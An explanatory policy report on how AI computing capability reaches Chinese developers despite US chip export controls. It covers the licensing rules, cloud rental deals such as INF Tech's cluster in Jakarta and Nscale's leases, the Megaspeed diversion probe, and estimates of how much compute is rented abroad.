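# Capability transfer without chips: cloud access, capital, joint ventures, researchers and model weights

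## What goes into a frontier AI model, and which parts do chip controls reach?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China to slow Chinese progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies use these chips to build and run AI models, the programs behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. Besides chips, building one takes methods, data, skilled people and a lot of money. These can all move between countries without any transfer of chips, as can the finished model. The effect of the restrictions therefore depends partly on how much capability reaches China through rented computing power, investment, joint ventures, researchers who change employer or country, and copies of models.

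### The inputs and the product

Developers train a model by starting with a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which at first are close to random. Specialised chips run a batch of text or other material through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this until the predictions are good. "Compute" is the industry's term for the processing power needed to train a model and to run the finished model for users.

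Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute was equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to answer users, so a company short of chips has to choose between improving its next model and serving more customers with its current one.

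"Algorithms" here means the design of the network, the training procedure, and the many small refinements that get a better model out of the same compute. Researchers have published some of this, and their employers keep the rest secret. Data includes text, code and images, along with examples of good answers that people or other models have written. Developers also need people with experience of training models. Even when a paper describes a training method in full, a team that has never run one at scale may lose weeks to crashed runs and bad settings that an experienced engineer would recognise at once. This kind of skill, learned by practice and hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge, and it spreads mainly when the people who have it move. The remaining inputs can be bought, but few firms can raise enough money. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

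All this produces the model's weights, which are a set of computer files. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run and modify the model. Many commercial developers keep the files to themselves and sell the model's answers. A customer sends a question over the internet, the developer's machines run the model, and only the reply goes back.

Chip controls directly limit compute and affect the other inputs only indirectly. With less compute, researchers can test fewer ideas, so their algorithms improve more slowly. But the controls don't stop scientists from taking jobs abroad, funds from sending money or people from downloading model weights.

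### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the chip controls. It mostly controls chips by requiring licences rather than banning them outright, and it decides how readily to grant those licences. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS lists AI chips for data centres under entry 3A090 of its list of controlled goods. The October 2023 version of that entry, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) and to most of the countries in two other groups. As BIS restated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter also needs a licence, even for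 chips going elsewhere, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Group D:5 or Macau. Shipping to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dublin therefore requires a licence. End-use controls also apply when the exporter knows that the goods will serve a restricted purpose, such as use in certain supercomputers. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods without a licence.

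US law still applies to a chip after its first sale, so a later owner who wants to send it to a third country may need a licence too. It also covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. This rule matters here because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure that it calls total processing performance (TPP). AI chips spend much of their time on one step, which is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a third. By industry convention this counts as two operations. The definition is

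TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers),

summed over all the processing units on the chip. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip gets through more operations when the numbers are shorter, and multiplying by the length roughly evens this out.

Take the H100. Nvidia's data sheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. BIS counts performance without the shortcut, which is half as high, or 1,979 trillion. The data sheet has already counted each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the 2 in the formula is already in the number:

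1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the H100 performs half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, but on numbers twice as long, so its total processing performance (TPP) is the same. That TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. BIS also controls some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon. Otherwise a buyer could get round the threshold by wiring together many small chips.

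Researchers use a related unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up fleets of mixed hardware. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of chip sales, converts each chip model by its peak speed at 8 bits, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents. Both measures record theoretical peak speed and don't account for memory, though a chip that has to wait for its memory runs well below its peak.

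### From October 2022 to the end of 2026

BIS issued the first of these controls in October 2022, rebuilt them around TPP a year later, and revised them again in December 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the expansion as coming "in fits and starts", and policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing worldwide and covered some model weights, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April officials halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits for China, and three months later they let sales resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved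 Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government. BIS put that policy into its regulations in January 2026. Its rule on remote access, which means using chips over a network from another place, took effect on 19 November 2026.

Legal sales to China now depend on the January rule change. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 falls under both limits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

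The US approved AI chip sales to China quickly, but deliveries lagged. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were approved between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so if most of these were H200s, the approved total came to roughly half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

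Beijing was holding the chips back as well, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped, without explaining why or whether they would resume. Some 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That number seems inconsistent with the sales figure, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what such a processor normally costs. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in another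 quarter or the count is too high. US law still allows licensed sales, but Nvidia has no current plans to make more.

### Why governments chose chips, and what critics answer

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI programme could target any of the inputs, but chips are the best suited to export controls. Few companies make them. By Voronoi's count, Nvidia alone accounted for about 65.5 per cent of the compute that the five main vendors shipped in the last quarter of 2025, while Huawei, the only Chinese company among the five, had about 3 per cent. Chips are also physical objects that travel as freight and end up in buildings with conspicuous power lines. OpenAI's data centres, for example, draw enough electricity for about 1.5 million American homes. Officials can also count chips, unlike ideas, so they can set limits such as the January 2026 cap at half of American shipments.

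Chips can still be smuggled despite their visibility. US authorities are investigating the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

A deeper objection to chip controls is that AI capability can move between countries without any chips being shipped. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access and that China could therefore "access our tech through the cloud". His bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House.

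American laboratories' own practice gives the objection some weight. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If two of the leading developers can build frontier models on other people's chips, a Chinese developer might do the same, and stopping chips at China's border would then achieve less than it appears to. Capability can also move in ways other than renting. An engineer who learned the work in California can take a job in Beijing, and a state's investment fund can buy into a laboratory. A developer anywhere can download published weights, or ask an American model a great many questions and train its own model on the replies. On this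 view, the United States has controlled the most visible route, which may not be the one that transfers the most capability.

All of that is possible, and some of it certainly happens, but it is harder to determine how much capability gets through. The channels also depend on one another, because downloaded weights need chips to run on and the engineer in Beijing needs a cluster to train on. Even when a chip is rented, somebody had to export it to a data centre, which gave BIS a legal basis for its remote access rule.

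### Use, possession and the ability to produce

A foreign company can use an AI capability, get a copy of it, or get the means to build the next one. People on both sides of this argument call all three "access", but they differ most in what the supplier can do if it changes its mind.

When a company in Shenzhen rents H100s in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and the operator can close the account within hours. Similarly, a model's developer can cut off a customer who pays for its answers, but it cannot take back the answers the customer has already received.

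A company that downloads a model's weights to its own computers can run the model without asking anyone, adapt it, and pass it on. The original developer can withhold the next version and may be able to sue over a breach of the licence, but it cannot get the file back. The loss shrinks as newer models overtake the copy.

Suppose instead that an engineer who has run large training projects at a frontier laboratory joins a competitor. The new employer gains part of the ability to produce such models. The former employer can sue over documents and trade secrets, but it cannot recover the engineer's judgement and experience. These do not become outdated as a file does, because the engineer keeps learning. The gain is harder to measure than the gain from a downloaded file. It may also be small, because one person knows only part of what a large team knows and can do little with that knowledge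 if the new employer lacks compute.

A developer that trains a model on rented chips keeps the weights when the lease ends, so a supplier that closes the account after the training run cuts off access to the chips but not to the model.

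## How can a company train on chips it is not allowed to buy?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip without a US licence could usually rent the same chip abroad without one. A renter sends data to someone else's hardware and gets back the results. Smugglers instead move the chips into China without the licence, and their customers get hardware they can use for years. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reported the arrest of four people on suspicion of such smuggling.

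### From the contract to the finished weights

Some Chinese organisations rent access to restricted chips from large American cloud companies, and others rent it from telecoms firms and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. According to TechRadar's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI*, state-linked bodies used Amazon Web Services and its competitors for this purpose.

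The contract depends on the size of the job. A team running small experiments can open an account and pay by the hour. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, assumed a price of $5 an hour for one H100. For a large training run, the chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, and over slow links they would spend much of their time waiting. A developer reserves a cluster, a block of chips wired together with very fast connections, for months or years. When Heim and Egan were writing, chips were scarce, and anyone who wanted more than 512 usually had to negotiate with the provider.

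For the biggest customers, a provider may order the hardware or build a whole data centre only after the tenant has signed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has planned a deployment on that scale in Malaysia, with about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder.

Heim and Egan also worked out what a very large run would take. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, with the chips achieving 40 per cent of their peak speed, a developer would need about 48,000 H100s. At $5 an hour for each chip, the rent comes to

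48,000 × 60 × 24 × $5 ≈ $346 million.

Next, the data has to reach the chips. A line carrying 10 gigabits a second needs about nine days to move a petabyte, which is a million gigabytes. Some companies fly the data instead. In March 2025 engineers from a Chinese company took hard drives of training data to a data centre in Malaysia, split among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*. Malaysian officials were checking the report when Fortune published AFP's story, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

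The renter's engineers can then log in from their home country, install their software and start the job, while the provider supplies power and cooling and replaces machines that fail. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers it needs to resume after a crash. A cautious renter copies the checkpoints home during the run. If the provider cancels the contract halfway through, the renter loses only the work done since the last copy, though it still needs other chips to finish.

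The trained model is easy to bring home. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. The line that took nine days to carry the petabyte can send it in about half an hour. When the contract ends, the renter also keeps the data, the code and whatever its engineers learned from the run.

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's workload without opening the customer's files. It counts chip-hours for billing and knows how the chips are connected. Heim and Egan explain how network traffic can also show whether a customer is training a model or running one for the public. During training, a lot of data moves between the chips and little leaves the cluster. A model in public use constantly sends replies to many addresses, though its traffic may drop at night. The model's purpose is much harder to establish, because customers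 can misstate it and some providers sell "confidential compute", a service designed to prevent the provider from inspecting the customer's work.

### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation that followed one such deal from California to Indonesia. The end user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* and PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* summarize the findings.

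Nvidia first sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. But Aivres is an American company and bought the chips inside the United States, so this sale was not an export.

Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. This sale was an export, but BIS did not yet require a licence to export the chips to Indonesia. According to Morrison Foerster, that requirement came only with the November 2026 rule. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies did not apply either, because it depended on the buyer, which was Indosat. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List.

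Finally, Indosat rented the computing power to INF Tech. Indosat had installed the servers in Jakarta by October 2025, and BIS did not treat supplying computing power as an export. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules. PC Gamer reported that the servers went on to China, but Tom's Hardware places them in Jakarta. The Jakarta report fits the lawyers' view much better, since sending the servers to China would have required a licence.

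Aivres had reportedly found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat committed to the purchase, so the American seller knew that a Chinese company would use the chips. That knowledge did not make the sale unlawful unless Aivres also knew of a prohibited purpose, such as weapons development. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research.

If INF Tech had bought the same servers and put them in the same building, Aivres would have needed a licence. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement had applied since November 2023, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a dispute among Trump administration officials over whether abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule had accidentally created a loophole.

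According to Tom's Hardware, the Diffusion Rule would have prevented the Jakarta deal. A former Commerce Department official told the Journal only that the rule would have given the government a chance to scrutinise the customer. Her claim is safer, because officials might have reviewed the deal and approved it.

Doubts about Aivres have grown since. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes Aivres as Inspur's renamed American subsidiary, which would be a closer tie than an indirect minority stake. The entry also mentions federal investigations. If investigators find that Inspur controlled Aivres, the lawyers' assessment of the chain may no longer hold.

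The cluster is small compared with those of the leading laboratories. A Blackwell chip of this type is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so INF Tech could use roughly 5,800 H100-equivalents, about 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. Under Heim and Egan's assumptions, the cluster would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. That is an eighth of their very large run, enough to train a useful model for finance but not to compete with OpenAI.

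### The law before November 2026

The legal position dated from an advisory opinion issued when companies had only begun to rent out computers over the internet. BIS (2009) reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to its customer, so the export regulations do not cover the service itself. It also reasoned that the provider does not become an exporter when the customer sends the results abroad, because the customer is the main beneficiary. On this reasoning, an American provider exported nothing when a client in Shanghai downloaded a model it had trained on the provider's machines. BIS added that providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality, but did need a licence if they knew that the service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles in certain countries.

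BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it. The law firm Wiley confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have needed a licence.

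By October 2023 BIS was publicly concerned that China could use cloud services to undermine the chip controls, and it asked for comments. That month, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department in Executive Order 14110 to propose a customer identification rule, which it did in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The order's initial threshold for such models was 10²⁶ operations.

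The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on training, but not for the identity checks, which also relied on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. The rule would probably not have covered the Jakarta deal anyway, because Indosat is not an American provider and was renting out its own machines rather than reselling an American service.

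In May 2025, as it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS took a narrower approach. It still allowed ordinary commercial training, but BIS (2025) warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips or support for training a model on behalf of a Chinese-headquartered customer if they knew the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS told companies not to "self-blind". Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* noted that the warning put providers on notice, which could make it easier for BIS to argue later that they knew.

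BIS also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. INF Tech's 32 racks, at roughly 120 kilowatts each, would together draw less than 4 megawatts.

When BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, its rule in the Federal Register also required Chinese buyers to screen their customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The November 2026 rule then brought large-scale rental to Chinese companies under the licensing system. Morrison Foerster says BIS used that rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments, so BIS may not share the lawyers' view of deals like INF Tech's.

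### Is renting safer than selling?

In a December 2023 paper submitted as a comment to BIS, Heim and Egan advised it not to ban chip rental entirely. Once a chip is exported, they argued, the United States has little control over who uses it or for what, and no way to switch it off. A cloud provider can check who the customer is throughout the contract, measure how much compute they use and stop the service.

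Heim and Egan proposed a "know-your-customer" scheme like the one banks follow. Providers would have to verify the identity and real owners of any customer whose use reached 10²⁶ operations, and cut it off if it failed the checks. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give providers time to prepare. Organisations on the Entity List could not rent above the threshold, but other Chinese companies could. Heim and Egan thought a blanket ban would send customers to less regulated countries and give China another reason to develop its own chips. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also advised against controls on American providers. It was more concerned about Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad, and the rules on Chinese-owned buyers already covered those.

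Heim and Egan's case is strong when a company rents chips to run a model for its users, because the service stops when the provider withdraws the chips. It is weaker for training, because by the time a government decides that a customer is dangerous, the customer may already have copied the model's weights to China. Renting is still safer than selling, since a company that buys chips gets the weights too and can train its next model on the same hardware. But the United States already restricted the sales, so for many Chinese companies the alternative to renting an advanced Nvidia chip was a weaker chip or a smuggled one. Compared with using a weaker chip, renting added to what they could do.

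The scheme also depends on providers who want to know their customers. In the suitcase case, the Chinese company had been renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors tightened their audits, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both expected to attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Heim and Egan had foreseen shell companies, which is why they wanted providers to collect the names of the real owners. But here the provider itself suggested the new entity, so a government would also need a way to check the provider and the legal power to do so. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill that would supply that power, argues that existing controls did not clearly cover rented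 compute.

INF Tech would have fallen below the threshold too, because its cluster would need more than 16 months of continuous training to reach 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan accepted this kind of gap because they wanted to catch frontier training without burdening everyone else. They suggested collecting figures on smaller rentals twice a year to spot worrying trends.

The Jakarta deal also gives some support to their concern about customers moving to other countries, since INF Tech rented from an Indonesian company rather than an American one. But Indosat still had to buy its chips from an American supplier, and that supplier knew who the tenant would be. If the sale had required a licence, BIS could have refused it or made Indosat agree to monitor INF Tech's use of the chips.

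## How much foreign computing power have Chinese developers rented?

INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is tiny compared with the biggest overseas leases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed public estimate. It estimates that Chinese organisations had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in early 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That was a little over a third of all the compute they could use. Renting was generally legal, so prosecutors had no reason to describe the deals in indictments, and cloud companies did not have to report them. Company filings give details of one cluster of 2,304 chips. Newspapers have reported far larger ones, mostly citing unnamed sources, and researchers have had to estimate the rest.

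### The reported deals

In September 2026 Nscale, a British cloud company whose backers include Nvidia, filed a prospectus for a share listing in New York. It reported revenue of $33 million for 2025 and warned investors that a few customers supplied much of its income, but it did not name the largest. Another Nscale filing, a $105 million loan agreement, names Spring (SG) as a customer with a contract for cloud services. The loan financed 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The Financial Times identified Spring as a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales, according to Dina's *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026).

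So the chips, the place and the contract are on file, while the link to ByteDance comes from a newspaper. The numbers fit together well. Spring's share of the revenue was about $24 million, which would pay for 2,304 chips for half a year at roughly $2.40 an hour each. Nscale signed the loan in June 2025. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per B200, the cluster comes to

2,304 × 2.5 = 5,760 H100-equivalents,

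the same as INF Tech's.

Nscale's Chinese business has grown since then. Its largest customer, again unnamed, provided 52 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. If that customer was ByteDance and paid a similar price, it was renting about 7,000 chips on average.

On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had agreed leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese technology companies. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) lists ByteDance leases in Iceland and Norway, and a plan for Tencent to use about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. Nscale had also discussed a lease with Alibaba, but the report did not present it as final. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) points out that the $3 billion figure comes from unnamed sources. The figure is about 90 times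 Nscale's 2025 revenue, so most of the computing power must not have been delivered yet.

The GB300 is a later Blackwell product with a similar peak speed at 8 bits, so Tencent's share is about 6,000 × 2.5 = 15,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia also uses the name for a module that contains two of these processors, and if the 6,000 are modules, the figure doubles to about 30,000.

Tencent had already signed a much larger contract with the American cloud company Oracle. It leased about 100,000 advanced chips in several South-East Asian data centres for five years, for about $7 billion with 30 per cent upfront, according to the Financial Times report that Dina summarised in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (2026). The report also relied on unnamed people, but Tencent's accounts give it some support. The company's cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026,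 and its chief financial officer blamed spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for compute.

The summary does not identify the chip model. If the chips are H100s or H200s, the lease is worth about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and if they are B200s, about 250,000. The price may offer a clue:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip per hour.

That price is a third less than ByteDance seems to have paid for its B200s in Norway. Tencent's chips might be older, but Tencent could also expect a large discount because it was ordering more than forty times as many, for five years.

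ByteDance plans to deploy 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these would add 90,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance also uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk had to assume a range for the size of that cluster and for the size of Alibaba's projects in South-East Asia.

| Tenant and provider | Place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Reported value | Evidence |
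|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,760 | About $24 million in 2025 | Filings; tenant identified by the press |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Part of about $3 billion | Unnamed sources; planned |
| ByteDance, Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells | 90,000 | More than $2.5 billion | Press report; planned |
| Tencent, Oracle | South-East Asia | About 100,000, model unknown | 100,000 to 250,000 | About $7 billion over five years | Unnamed sources |

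These four deals total between 211,000 and 361,000 H100-equivalents, and filings document less than 3 per cent of that. Even the higher total is only about a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate of a million, and some of the chips were not yet running when ChinaTalk made its estimate. Most of the million must therefore be in clusters whose size is not public.

### Megaspeed: rental, smuggling or both?

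Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, may have been one of the largest suppliers of rented chips to Chinese customers. US authorities also suspect it of sending chips to China, which is legally different from renting them out.

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in March 2023, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Singapore's corporate records show that its total assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, quotes press findings that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Its suppliers were reportedly Nvidia and Aivres, the Californian company that sold INF Tech's servers to Indosat. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's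 sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Megaspeed is suspected of renting the 86,000 chips to Chinese companies. If it kept them in its South-East Asian data centres and let those companies use them over the internet, it was doing roughly what Indosat did for INF Tech, on a far larger scale. The chips would amount to between 86,000 H100-equivalents (if all were H100s) and 215,000 (if all were B200s).

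Megaspeed's customers are much less well documented than its purchases. An Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to Singapore filings examined by Reuters. Two unnamed people also told Reuters that a former Megaspeed executive had business dealings with Tencent and Alibaba (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). The loan does not prove that Alibaba rented any chips, although a large tenant might well lend money to its data-centre operator.

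The suspicion of smuggling concerns the other 50,000. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of them were B200s, which gives about 110,000 H100-equivalents:

40,000 × 2.5 + 10,000 × 1 = 110,000.

Its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Chips missing from a count may be in transit or in a warehouse. The Financial Times has described smuggling routes through several South-East Asian countries, but in late November it was still unknown how the chips had supposedly reached China, or how many had, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026).

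The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore followed in February 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected a site with Singaporean police. The US Justice Department later took over the criminal part of the investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which sets out this timeline, found no report of criminal charges.

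On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would deny them licences. The companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, which is a much lower standard than proof. It did not state that any diversion had taken place.

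Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips. It describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Beijing has called the separate accusation that Megaspeed's former chief executive spied for China "groundless", according to [AsiaOne's report on the listing].

### Where the estimate of a million comes from

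ChinaTalk's analyst used a Monte Carlo simulation. He gave each uncertain quantity a range, had a computer repeatedly draw values from those ranges, and looked at the spread of the totals. The ranges covered the Oracle cluster in Johor (which affected the result most), Tencent's and Alibaba's projects, and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. For the data centres in that last group, he relied on tender documents and other reports. He then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. The multiplier is necessary because many deals never become public, but it is largely a guess.

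King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set upper and lower limits instead. For the upper limit, she started with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, which left 16 million. She then subtracted what the leading American laboratories use and some of the remaining buyers' chips, which left about 9 million that anyone could rent. For the lower limit, she added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported, which came to 670,000.

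Chinese companies would reach the upper limit only if they rented every available chip. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. That falls within ChinaTalk's range, but the two estimates rely on some of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Electricity offers a rough check. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expected China's largest cloud and internet companies to double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. If racks like INF Tech's, with 72 chips and a draw of about 120 kilowatts, took up all of it, they would supply

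2,000,000 ÷ 120 × 72 × 2.5 = 3 million H100-equivalents.

The real number must be much lower, because some of the power goes to cooling, ordinary servers and older chips, and tenants often lease space before they fill it. A million is therefore possible on this measure, but so are half a million and two million. The forecast leaves out hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, and it predates the November 2026 rule.

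Most of the known rentals are in South-East Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips inside the United States as well, but prefer other countries because the US government can more easily gather intelligence at home. If so, the American part of the total is especially hard to estimate.

### Compared with domestic, imported and smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimated the other sources of Chinese compute in the same unit.

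| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | King: 670,000 to 9 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The central estimates add up to about 2.8 million, of which rented chips make up 36 per cent. If the other three estimates stayed at their central values, the rented share would range from about 25 per cent at the low end of the rental estimate to 50 per cent at the high end. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its workloads and also arrived at 2.8 million, but its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The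 match also supports only the total, which could be right even if ChinaTalk had counted too many rented chips and too few smuggled ones.

The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and analysts can use their financial accounts. It does not include the H200s that the US government began to approve in December 2025. The estimate of domestic production is less certain, because Chinese chips may be slower than advertised.

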